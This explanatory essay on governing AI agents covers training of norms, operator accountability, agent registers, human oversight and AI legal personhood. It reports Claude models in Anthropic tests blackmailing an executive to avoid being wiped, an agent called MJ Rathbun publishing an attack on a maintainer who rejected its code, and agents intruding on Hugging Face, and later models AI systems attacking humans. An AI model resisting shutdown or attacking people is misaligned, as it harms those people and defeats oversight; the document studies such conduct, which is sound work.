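Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that outside penalties would be hard to transfer to AI, but that guilt and shame had a natural counterpart. A developer could train a system to assign a lower value to an action whenever it predicts that people would judge the action wrong. In a talk that the Foresight Institute summarised, Hadfield noted that people go on learning from the consequences of their behaviour throughout their lives, and that other people's punishments range from prison to a raised eyebrow. An agent with fixed parameters, by contrast, has to acquire most of its scruples during training.

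Experiments at Anthropic have tested how far such scruples carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios, including one in which an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models in Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed him. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and what they learned did not carry over reliably to work with tools. In one output, a model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but still put its assigned goal first. Unlike the robot, the model could predict the community's judgement, but it gave that judgement too little weight.

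This example also suggests that AI agents may have something to lose. The model acted to avoid being wiped, and its stated reason was that it could not otherwise pursue its goal. Threatening an agent with shutdown may therefore influence it, but in this case the threat led to worse behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving properly in scenarios like those in their three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. This reduced misbehaviour across the tests only from 22 per cent to 15. When the examples also showed the system explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such examples to about 1 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the AI system only gave advice worked equally well. The model trained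 on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on scenarios like those in the tests improved the test results without a matching improvement elsewhere.

In further experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, though few if any of the stories involved blackmail. The benefit also survived later training. This is fairly good evidence that an AI system can learn a norm in one setting and follow it in a rather different one, but it comes from older models and from tests designed by the company that makes them. Kutasov and colleagues also say that the methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Deleting a test file is closer to such cheating than blackmail is.

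A person who changes names may escape a bad reputation but keeps the same conscience, whereas a new name like the phone seller's may make some AI models behave worse. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the system in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model had learned good conduct partly as a trait of a character called Claude, and relied on what it had read about AI systems in general when playing another character. Models also gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs and "your" beliefs, and this gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The sabotage result comes from one 2025 model and may not hold for current ones.

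Examples of good conduct are incomplete instructions. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing the values the models were supposed to have, and then on examples of the desired behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. The examples left open why the behaviour was right, and the documents supplied the reasons, much as custom fills the gaps in a contract.

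People get that background from parents, colleagues, courts and many others, and no single party writes it. Much of Claude's comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's intentions for the model's values and is its final authority on them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had argued against building in any particular community's norms, because norms vary so much, and wanted systems that could work out the norms of whatever community they were in. A general principle such as honesty may apply well across communities, but rules about whose property an agent may touch, or whom it should tell about a fault, often depend on where the agent is working.

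In December, Lindsey, of Anthropic, gave a less encouraging account than the experiments published in May. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended values, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over and some does not. Together, the two accounts suggest that a developer cannot assume a model has adopted a norm just because it follows that norm in the situations used for training.

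Human norms do not carry over perfectly either. Someone who would never steal from a friend may still pad an expenses claim. Other ties can help restrain that employee, who also has a salary, a reputation and perhaps a fear of being caught. When an AI agent's training fails, usually little restrains it except its permissions and the people in charge of it. An employer can put pressure on an employee's conscience but cannot rewrite it. The people in charge of an AI agent can change what it learned in training, and so can anyone who has downloaded the model's parameters and has enough skill and computing power to retrain it with different examples.

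## How could every AI agent be tied to a person who answers for it?

Sanctions that work through an AI agent's operator are useless if nobody can find that person. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked in February 2026, knew within hours that software had written the attack, but he had no way to learn whose software it was.

### The agent called MJ Rathbun

The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had set the task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent then looked him up and published about 1,100 words against him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

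Shambaugh found from activity records that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had posted the attack eight hours into that stretch. This suggests that no person was typing, but a person could still have ordered the attack beforehand.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to Shambaugh, the operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. The agent's plain-English instructions, which it could edit, described it as a "scientific programming God" and included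 an order not to stand down. The operator claimed not to know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The operator's share of the blame varies a good deal across these possibilities, but in all three Shambaugh needed a person he could ask to explain the attack and take it down.

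### When there is no operator to find

MJ Rathbun had an operator who was hiding. Seán Boddy and coauthors, in an article featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), worry more about agents that have no principal at all. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) describes several ways an agent could end up without one, or nearly so. Someone may release an agent on purpose, or die while it is running. The owner may be a shell company with no assets, or live in a country that foreign courts cannot reach. An agent may create another agent, which creates another, until nobody can connect the last one to the person who started the first.

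Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, has designed rules for such cases. Her article, featured in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, sorts deployments into three categories. In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In the second, the developer and deployer are separate but known, as when a shop uses another company's model to answer customers. In the third, nobody can identify either.

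Rajagopalan tests each category against agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability, and finds that all five fail in the third, ownerless agents. They fail at different points, but always because nobody is there to bear the responsibility. Agency law needs a principal, products liability needs a manufacturer or seller, and even strict liability needs a defendant. Making the law harsher therefore does not help the victim of an ownerless agent.

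But pure examples of the third category may be rare, because anonymous operators often use a well-known company's model, as MJ Rathbun's operator probably did. In those cases the developer is known and only the deployer is unidentified. The victim could try to sue the developer, but a developer with millions of customers may have done nothing wrong.

### Six layers of rules

Rajagopalan's alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road haulage. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. Together they should make it possible to find a responsible person, hold that person liable and stop the activity.

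Suppose a retired teacher, Dana, sets up an agent to sell hiking guides online and lets it pay for its server out of the sales. Dana dies, no relative knows about the agent, and it keeps running. A year later it starts posting false stories about walkers who got lost using a rival's maps. The table shows how each layer might work in this case, alongside a familiar rule from transport.

| Layer | Familiar version | What it could do about Dana's agent |
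|---|---|---|
| Registration | Owners register an aircraft before flying it | Give Dana's name and a second contact |
| Identification | Drones in the US broadcast an identity code in flight | Attach a code to the false posts, so that the rival can look up the entry |
| Verification | Inspectors check a pilot's and an aircraft's papers | Reveal, at a yearly check, that nobody is in charge any more |
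| Financial responsibility | Haulage firms carry insurance | Pay the rival, even if Dana left no money |
| Lifecycle traceability | Maintenance records stay with an aircraft when it is sold | Show which model was running, on whose instructions, and whether it had created other agents |
| Suspension | Regulators ground an unsafe aircraft | Get the server and payment companies to cut the agent off |

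Registration and identification would achieve little alone, because they lead the rival to Dana, who is dead. The insurer is more useful because it still exists, has money, and would lose some of it if the agent harmed someone. It therefore has a reason to ask every year whether anyone is supervising the agent. If no one replies, the insurer can cancel the policy, which can trigger the agent's suspension before it does any harm.

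All this assumes that Dana registered the agent. Aircraft need runways and ships need ports, and officials there can turn away anything without papers. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are the companies that sell computing power, access to models and payment services, and the websites where agents post. Unless the law requires some of these companies to refuse unregistered agents, the other layers will reach only people who register voluntarily. Dana's agent could not avoid such checks because it rents a server and takes card payments, but an agent that ran on a hacked server and traded in cryptocurrency might avoid them.

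An AI system can sometimes be stopped before anyone knows who is responsible for it. In an article featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez compares two cases from 2026. In July, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. In June, the US government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Stopping a system without identifying the people involved may therefore affect many who have done nothing wrong. Perez also points out that neither stop relied on a law designed for AI. The government used export controls, and Hugging Face used its own defences.

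### Identifiers and registers

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a way to keep track of the models, runs and accounts that might be sanctioned. They would give an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and let anyone dealing with it look up related information. They compare this to aircraft IDs, which identify a particular Boeing 747 but also lead investigators to what is known about other 747s. If an agent lied to a customer, an ID could show which run was responsible and whether other runs of the same model had lied too. People could also use the ID to find out whom to contact to shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile for agents that can have large effects, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

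*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers IDs together with real-time monitoring and activity logs. A victim can use an ID to find out where to ask, and the log helps establish what happened. Shambaugh had only the public part of a log, from GitHub, so he could show when the agent was active but not what its operator had told it.

An ID is not much use if anyone can copy it. Shambaugh improvised a check by asking anyone who claimed to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. He said they could stay anonymous, since this would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing who they were. A register has to establish both control and identity, and identity is harder because people can sign up with false names or through shell companies.

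In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a register of AI agents modelled partly on company law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the register as having three tiers. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records what the agent is for, who is responsible for it, which data it can use and how autonomous it is, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. Full registration adds a surety bond, under which a third party promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the deployer does not. It also adds a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

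The legal protection is meant to encourage deployers to register, but it will mostly attract careful ones. Someone who wants to stay anonymous, like MJ Rathbun's operator, is unlikely to register in exchange for protection from lawsuits, because nobody can sue an operator they can't identify. A voluntary register could still be useful if websites treated unregistered agents with more suspicion.

China has gone further than most governments in planning such a scheme. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China answered questions about a policy document on AI agents that it had issued with two other government bodies. Accounts of the document differ on how far the plans have advanced. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the authorities plan a national platform to assign digital IDs to agents, with compulsory filing and product recalls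 in high-risk sectors such as healthcare. Geopolitechs describes only research into registration platforms, digital identities and declarations of what an agent can do. Neither account describes a register already in operation.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register them. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the entry records that a system exists and who provides it. That would help a regulator looking for a type of recruitment software, but not a person trying to find out who is running a particular agent. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer also compared thirteen official documents that bear on AI agents. In Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), he argues that they share words such as "accountability" but use them quite differently.

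### Loyalty and disclosure

Registers help after something has gone wrong. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) draw on the law governing human agents to look for ways to make AI agents behave better beforehand. Under that law, an assistant told to send a document overnight has implied authority to choose a courier if none is named. An assistant who spends $150 when the limit was $100 may have to pay the extra $50. Software has no money of its own, so its designers have to prevent the overspending.

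Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected two other parts of agency law. The first is the duty of loyalty. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy a product for under $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it for $450 because the company that provides the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has done what the user asked, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

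The second is disclosure, which protects the people an agent deals with. Before they decide whether to do business, they need to know that the agent represents someone, and preferably whom. Human agents who conceal their principal are generally bound by the contract themselves, so the other side still has someone to sue. An AI agent can't be bound or sued, which makes disclosure more important for software than for people. Disclosure also has to cover more than the fact that the agent is an AI. MJ Rathbun's profile contained a string of crab and shrimp emoji, from which Willison guessed that it ran on OpenClaw, but it didn't identify the operator.

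Desai and Riedl would enforce some limits outside the agent. Agents usually act through APIs, the interfaces by which one program sends requests to another, and the receiving server can reject those requests. For example, a bank's server can refuse any payment above $100, even if someone has persuaded the agent to attempt it. They argue that this control may be stronger than the threat of a lawsuit against a human agent. They look to training to make agents loyal, and they also want agents to explain what they are about to do so that users can prevent mistakes rather than have to reverse them.

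Spending limits are useful against an agent that orders too much, but they would not stop the $450 purchase, which is within the user's budget. Training is also a weak answer, because the company that would have to train the agent to be loyal profits when it isn't. A regulator could help by showing the agent the same two offers many times, sometimes with a commission for the company and sometimes without, to see whether its choices change. Loyalty also protects only the principal. If MJ Rathbun's operator had wanted to hurt Shambaugh, a perfectly loyal agent would have written the same post.

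The *Restatement* on agency treats software as a mere instrument. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting it, extends that view to today's AI agents in an article that Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. This does not contradict Desai and Riedl, who use the law as a list of harms to design against and do not claim that software owes anyone a duty. But it means the overcharged customer would need a legal claim against the company, since disloyalty by a tool is not a legal wrong.

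### Keeping a human in control

Another approach is to require a person to control what the system does. Many older laws already have this effect. AEI's *Human by Law* mentions that US freight trains must have two crew members, and that a doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence.

The usual demand in debates about autonomous weapons is for "meaningful human control". In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined this phrase more precisely with two conditions, neither of which requires someone to approve every action. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for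 its effects.

If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, the agent failed the tracking condition, because the operator wanted it to fix bugs and it made a personal attack instead. It is doubtful that the tracing condition was met either. The operator set the agent up and could have stopped it, but gave it so little attention that they could hardly have known what it was likely to do. A register would not have changed this, because the person it names may not understand the system any better than before.

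The EU's AI Act puts part of this idea into law. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties depend on what the system is used for, such as recruitment or credit scoring, so they would not normally cover a hobbyist's coding agent.

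Even competent people can miss an AI system's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green also warned that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable.

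Better AI does not remove this difficulty and may make it worse. In an essay featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the legal scholar Thomas A. Smith considers a system whose advice is reliably better than the human's own judgement. Following the advice is sensible each time, and many institutions ask for reasons only from those who depart from it. After years of this, the human may have lost the skill to notice the rare case in which the system is wrong. Smith offers no experiment, but his argument fits the radiologists' results fairly well, since even the experts often followed bad advice.

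Employers could at least measure how often reviewers miss an AI agent's errors. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice, and a firm could plant errors in an agent's work in the same way. A reviewer who missed most of them would have little control over the agent, even if overseeing it was their job. Firms could also ask people to review less. If agents have somewhere to report problems, as in Gomez's experiment, a person can think harder about ten such reports than about a thousand routine commands.

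Some decisions may need a human for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that when a state exercises authority over people, someone must remain answerable however capable its software becomes. They add that having a human present does not ensure this. If a benefits officer has ninety seconds to check each AI decision, making that officer answer for the errors creates a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. It would be fairer to hold the manager who set that time limit accountable.

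### Privacy, small developers and evasion

A public register of agents would reveal a lot about their owners, such as who is using one to look for a new job or investigate a powerful company. Chan and colleagues recognise that visibility can threaten privacy and concentrate power. Car number plates offer a partial solution, because anyone can read a plate but only certain people with a good reason can look up the keeper. A similar register for agents would have let Shambaugh file a complaint without exposing the operator's name to an angry crowd. Such a register would be less reassuring in a country where people need to hide from the government.

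Registration could also spread to people who have no agent. A rule that websites must turn away unregistered agents works only if websites can tell agents from people. As agents get better at passing for human, the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask everyone to prove they are human, and then ordinary users lose some anonymity too.

Insurance and bonds cost a large company little, but they could stop a student from trying out an idea. Aviation rules often exempt small risks. In the US, hobbyists do not have to register drones that weigh less than 250 grams. A similar exemption for AI agents would have to depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only edits files on its owner's laptop could be exempt, while one that spends money or writes to strangers would have to be registered. Under that rule, MJ Rathbun would have had to be registered, even though it was a hobby project.

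Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to tie to a person. Shambaugh wants rules on identification and operators' liability, but he notes that the major AI companies' safeguards don't cover models running on people's own computers. No company can switch off such a copy or see its logs. The operator still needs an internet connection, and usually accounts on other people's websites, so checks would have to happen there. MJ Rathbun could not have attacked anyone in public without somewhere to publish. But requiring websites to check every account is a much heavier burden than requiring a few AI companies to check their customers.

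Many shipowners have long evaded strict rules by registering their ships in countries with lax ones. Other countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports and detaining unsafe ones. Governments could likewise require any agent that takes payments from their residents to have an ID from a register they trust, wherever its operator lives. This would catch agents that sell things, but it would do little about agents that only publish insults or operators who are willing to break into someone else's server.

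## Should AI systems become legal persons?

A register can lead a victim to the person behind an AI agent, but that helps little if no such person exists or the person has no money. Some lawyers and computer scientists therefore propose letting victims sue the agent itself. That would require the agent to be a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Legal personhood doesn't depend on having a mind, since companies have it and many legal systems once denied it, wholly or partly, to enslaved people.

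Suppose an AI agent runs cold stores for fish merchants and keeps its commission in a digital wallet, which holds $20,000. It switches off the wrong room and ruins a merchant's salmon, worth $100,000. At present, the wallet belongs to the agent's owner, and the merchant can claim the whole loss from that owner if the ordinary rules of contract or negligence allow it. If the agent were a legal person, it could own the wallet and owe the debt itself. The merchant might then get only $20,000 from the agent and have to seek the other $80,000 from someone else.

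### Companies, ships, idols and rivers

*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) traces artificial persons to Roman law, which let a town or religious body act as a single person. Guilds, charitable trusts and companies gained this status later. It solved practical problems, such as how a group could keep its property and debts when its members died or left.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares two less familiar examples. Ships have legal status mainly so that they can be held liable for harm. A ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country or hides behind shell companies, so maritime law lets the victim sue the ship. A court can arrest it, and can sell it if the owner does not come forward and pay. The legal status of the Whanganui River in New Zealand is mainly meant to protect it. The river became a legal person in 2017, after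 a struggle of more than a century by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor.

Indian law treats Hindu idols as persons, which keeps gifts to a temple dedicated to worship there. In 1925, the Privy Council in London heard a family's dispute over where to keep its idol and ruled that the idol should have its own representative in court, someone with no stake in the dispute.

| Legal person | What the arrangement achieves | Who acts for it | What it has |
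|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Investors can pool money, and contracts outlast them | Directors | Its own assets, separate from its owners' |
| Ship | Victims can claim even if the owner is out of reach | The owner, if the owner appears | Its own value, since a court can sell it |
| Hindu idol | Gifts stay tied to worship | A human manager | Temple property |
| Whanganui River | The river's interests count in decisions about it | Two guardians, one chosen by Māori and one by the government | Parts of the riverbed |

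Legal personhood can come in parts. A company can own land and sue people, but it cannot vote or marry. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two leading theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, anything that holds legal rights or duties is a legal person. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate legal positions, such as having basic rights or being open to liability. Neither theory limits personhood to human beings, so a legislature that saw good reason could extend some of it to AI systems.

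### Electronic persons and companies without people

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The request had no legal force. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU, objected that makers would have less reason to prevent harm if the robot were liable. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) attributes the proposal's failure to vague criteria, weak safeguards for accountability, opposition from industry and a lack of practical detail. By 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems had no legal personality.

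In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner proposed a narrower legal status for software agents, with only enough legal capacity to represent someone else. An agent could sign contracts for a company, and its own misconduct would count as a breach of duty for which the company must pay. Claims based on employers' liability now lack a wrong committed by the agent, and this rule would supply one. The fish merchant could then claim all $100,000 from the company that used the agent. Where people and software work too closely together to separate their contributions, Teubner would hold the human-machine team liable as a unit. Where many programs interact and nobody can trace the cause of the harm, a shared risk pool would pay.

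The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that US law might already allow a company run only by a program. A founder sets up a limited liability company, adopts an agreement that the company will do whatever the program decides, and then resigns as its only member. If the law requires a company to have members, the founder can set up two companies, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, replied in 2017 that such companies would help people escape responsibility and commit crimes, and called for reforms to prevent them.

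Brensing thinks that newer rules requiring companies to disclose their human owners partly address LoPucki's concern. They now do less to address it in the United States, because the Treasury exempted domestic companies from the main federal rule in March 2025. If the cold-store agent controlled a company of Bayern's kind, the merchant could sue the company and collect $20,000, but would have no human owner to pursue for the rest.

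### Penalties without a vote

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would split up the usual bundle of rights and duties and give each kind of AI agent only the parts that solve a problem, without asking whether the agent really is a person. An agent might be subject to lawsuits and penalties but unable to vote, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage". They are most concerned with agents that have no identifiable owner, the same cases that led Rajagopalan to propose compulsory registration.

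In one version of the scheme, an AI agent must register before it can do business, and the registration becomes a title that a court can take away. The agent may also have to hold capital or insurance. If it causes harm, the court seizes its money or title, and companies that supply AI models refuse to serve it. To stop a punished agent from copying itself and starting again under another name, registrars would record which agent created which, and could put the copies on probation.

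The required capital has a Roman precedent. Some slave owners gave a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Such a cap could leave the fish merchant worse off, since an owner who would have owed $100,000 would now owe $20,000. Compulsory insurance for $100,000 would solve this problem, but a legislature can require owners to insure their agents without making the agents legal persons.

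The comparison with ships also has weaknesses. A ship is valuable and exists in one place, and its owner usually wants it back. An agent's software may be a copy of something anyone can download, in which case selling it would raise very little. The agent's right to do business would be worth more only if most businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents. Courts can also seize things without treating them as persons. American prosecutors often bring forfeiture cases against property itself, as in the 2006 decision *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. Lawmakers could create a similar procedure for an ownerless wallet.

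Personhood would add more if an ownerless agent did useful work that people wanted to continue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps doing so after its owner dies. Its customers would need a way to make and enforce contracts with it, which a power to seize its money does not provide.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

An AI agent that owns nothing has no property to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes to change that by letting some future systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrongfully damage them. The proposal covers systems that can pursue long-term plans at least as well as people can. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary. They argue that the proposal would make humans safer, whether or not AI systems deserve anything.

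Their argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and an AI system with different goals each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would get more if neither attacked than if both did.

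By itself, a right against deletion might not help. Suppose the law makes humans give up 1,500 points to treat the AI system better. The system then gets 1,500 points if it obeys, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500, more than they would get by leaving it alone. But this bargain is fragile. If a one-sided attack brings humans 3,999 points instead of 5,000, they cannot give up the necessary 1,000 and still do better than they would by leaving the system alone. The system also has reason to doubt that humans will keep a promise that requires them to give up so much.

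Contracts are different because both sides gain. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each side gets 3 points from a trade, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and that in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are only loosely relevant to AI because they concern humans, who have similar needs and similar strength.

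"AI Rights for Human Safety" claims that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. The paper's model supports a weaker conclusion, that trade keeps the peace only if each side trusts the other to keep trading. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 points by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains stable.

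They also ignore discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. More trades are not always enough, however. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points, so attacking is worth more. Trading would be worth more again if each trade were worth over 5 points before discounting. But an AI system that expected its developer to replace it within a year might discount the future much more steeply.

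Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain a system powerful enough to defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, and that a weaker system might use its earnings to become that powerful. They would therefore combine the rights with duties. The law might forbid an AI system to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and might require it to report how it uses its computing power. Courts could enforce these duties by taking the system's property or barring it from certain kinds of business.

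If the cold-store agent wanted its $20,000 for some purpose of its own, the prospect of losing the money might make it more careful. But it can lose no more than $20,000, however large a loss it causes. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it also arises with people and companies that have little money.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving advanced AI systems inalienable ownership of their parameters and the computing power they need to exist. This might reassure a system that feared deletion, but it would weaken the deterrent that Salib and Goldstein want, because a court could not take the agent's most valuable property to pay the merchant.

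### An AI-run company under human control

Brensing proposes a structure that works within existing company law. A human controls a holding company, which owns and directs an operating company. An AI system makes the operating company's day-to-day decisions, while the company signs contracts and owns assets. The holding company can veto decisions and shut the system down. The operating company's articles restrict what it may do, independent auditors review it every year, and a crime or serious security breach immediately suspends the AI system's control. Brensing describes a pilot under development with a company in Cyprus.

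This design avoids many of the difficulties of creating a new kind of person, because only the two companies are legal persons. It does not clearly solve the merchant's problem. Brensing writes that the holding company bears ultimate liability, but under ordinary company law a parent does not owe its subsidiary's debts. The merchant could recover the missing $80,000 if the holding company had guaranteed it or was at fault, or if a court disregarded the separation between the companies, which courts seldom do. A written guarantee would be the simplest solution, provided the holding company had money. Brensing also wants half of the operating company's net profits to go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities. Some of that money could instead form a reserve for victims.

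### What a legal name does not supply

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a well-known case against AI personhood in 2017, in response to the European Parliament. They feared that people would avoid legal risks by having AI persons take them instead. For example, the owner of the cold-store agent could withdraw everything from its wallet each month except the money needed to pay for the server. If the salmon spoiled, the merchant would have a valid claim, but the agent would have almost no money to pay it.

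Governments set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin, and it ran out of money when the price collapsed in 1985. Its creditors tried to recover their losses from the member governments, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the contracts were with the council alone. An AI system that was a legal person could leave its creditors in the same position, and they might not even have member governments to lobby.

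Brensing replies that this objection applies to schemes that replace human liability, whereas the holding company is meant to add to it. Brensing also points out that responsibility is already spread among developers, deployers and suppliers of data, so a single defendant would make it clear to victims whom to sue first. A legislature could provide this advantage just as well by making the deployer the first defendant in every case.

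Making the cold-store agent a legal person would not add any money to its wallet. The agent would also need someone to receive the merchant's claim and argue its side, and the dispute over the idol shows that people may disagree about who that should be. Even if the merchant won, the judgment would not stop the agent. When a court closes a company, the staff eventually stop coming to work, but a program runs until someone cuts off its server. The merchant would need an order against the company that supplies the server, and a court could make that order whether or not the agent was a legal person.

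### Laws against AI personhood

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Under a 2022 Idaho law, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". A 2024 Utah law stops government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in a longer list of things, including AI. Liebman reports that the Idaho bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. A North Dakota bill originally excluded companies from personhood as well, but the version that passed only defines "person" for use in the state's statutes.

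Liebman objects that the Idaho and Utah laws fit neither leading theory of personhood, since they exclude animals and AI for not being human but do not exclude companies. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that state legislators judged personhood by genetics, which let some of them recognise embryos as persons while refusing AI. The inconsistency may matter more to legal theorists than to the fish merchant, who could not sue the agent in Idaho but could still sue its owner for the whole $100,000, which is normally the better claim. The ban matters more if the agent has no owner. It also leaves open what to do about an ordinary company that lets an AI system make all its decisions.

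### Can constraining an AI agent wrong it?

A legislature can make something a legal person without owing it anything morally, as it does with companies. Whether fining, pausing or retraining an AI agent could wrong the agent itself is a separate question that depends on whether the agent is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake.

A moral agent is someone we can fairly hold responsible. A being such as a newborn baby can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. On the traditional view, a moral agent must be able to deliberate and to recognise moral requirements, and both abilities depend on consciousness. Formosa and colleagues argue that a future AI system might have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious. Since they hold that moral patienthood does require consciousness, such a system could have duties but would have no moral claims on anyone.

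Not everyone accepts that a being must be conscious to have welfare. Salib and Goldstein mention a view on which welfare consists in achieving one's goals, so an unconscious agent could be worse off when people stop it from achieving them. This view has a practical advantage, because goals are easier to observe than experiences. But anyone who holds it has to explain why beating a chess program does not harm the program.

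If an AI agent were conscious, some constraints would still be easier to justify than others. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that legal recognition would not give an AI system a right to operate freely, and that people could take it offline for a time without lasting harm. A paused program could resume exactly where it stopped, whereas a prisoner loses years of life. Deleting the agent or retraining it to have different goals is harder to defend. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes to reconcile rights with safety through due process and the balancing of rights. Under this approach, a court could treat the cold-store agent much like an arrested suspect. The authorities would pause the agent at once, and someone independent would decide later whether to delete it.

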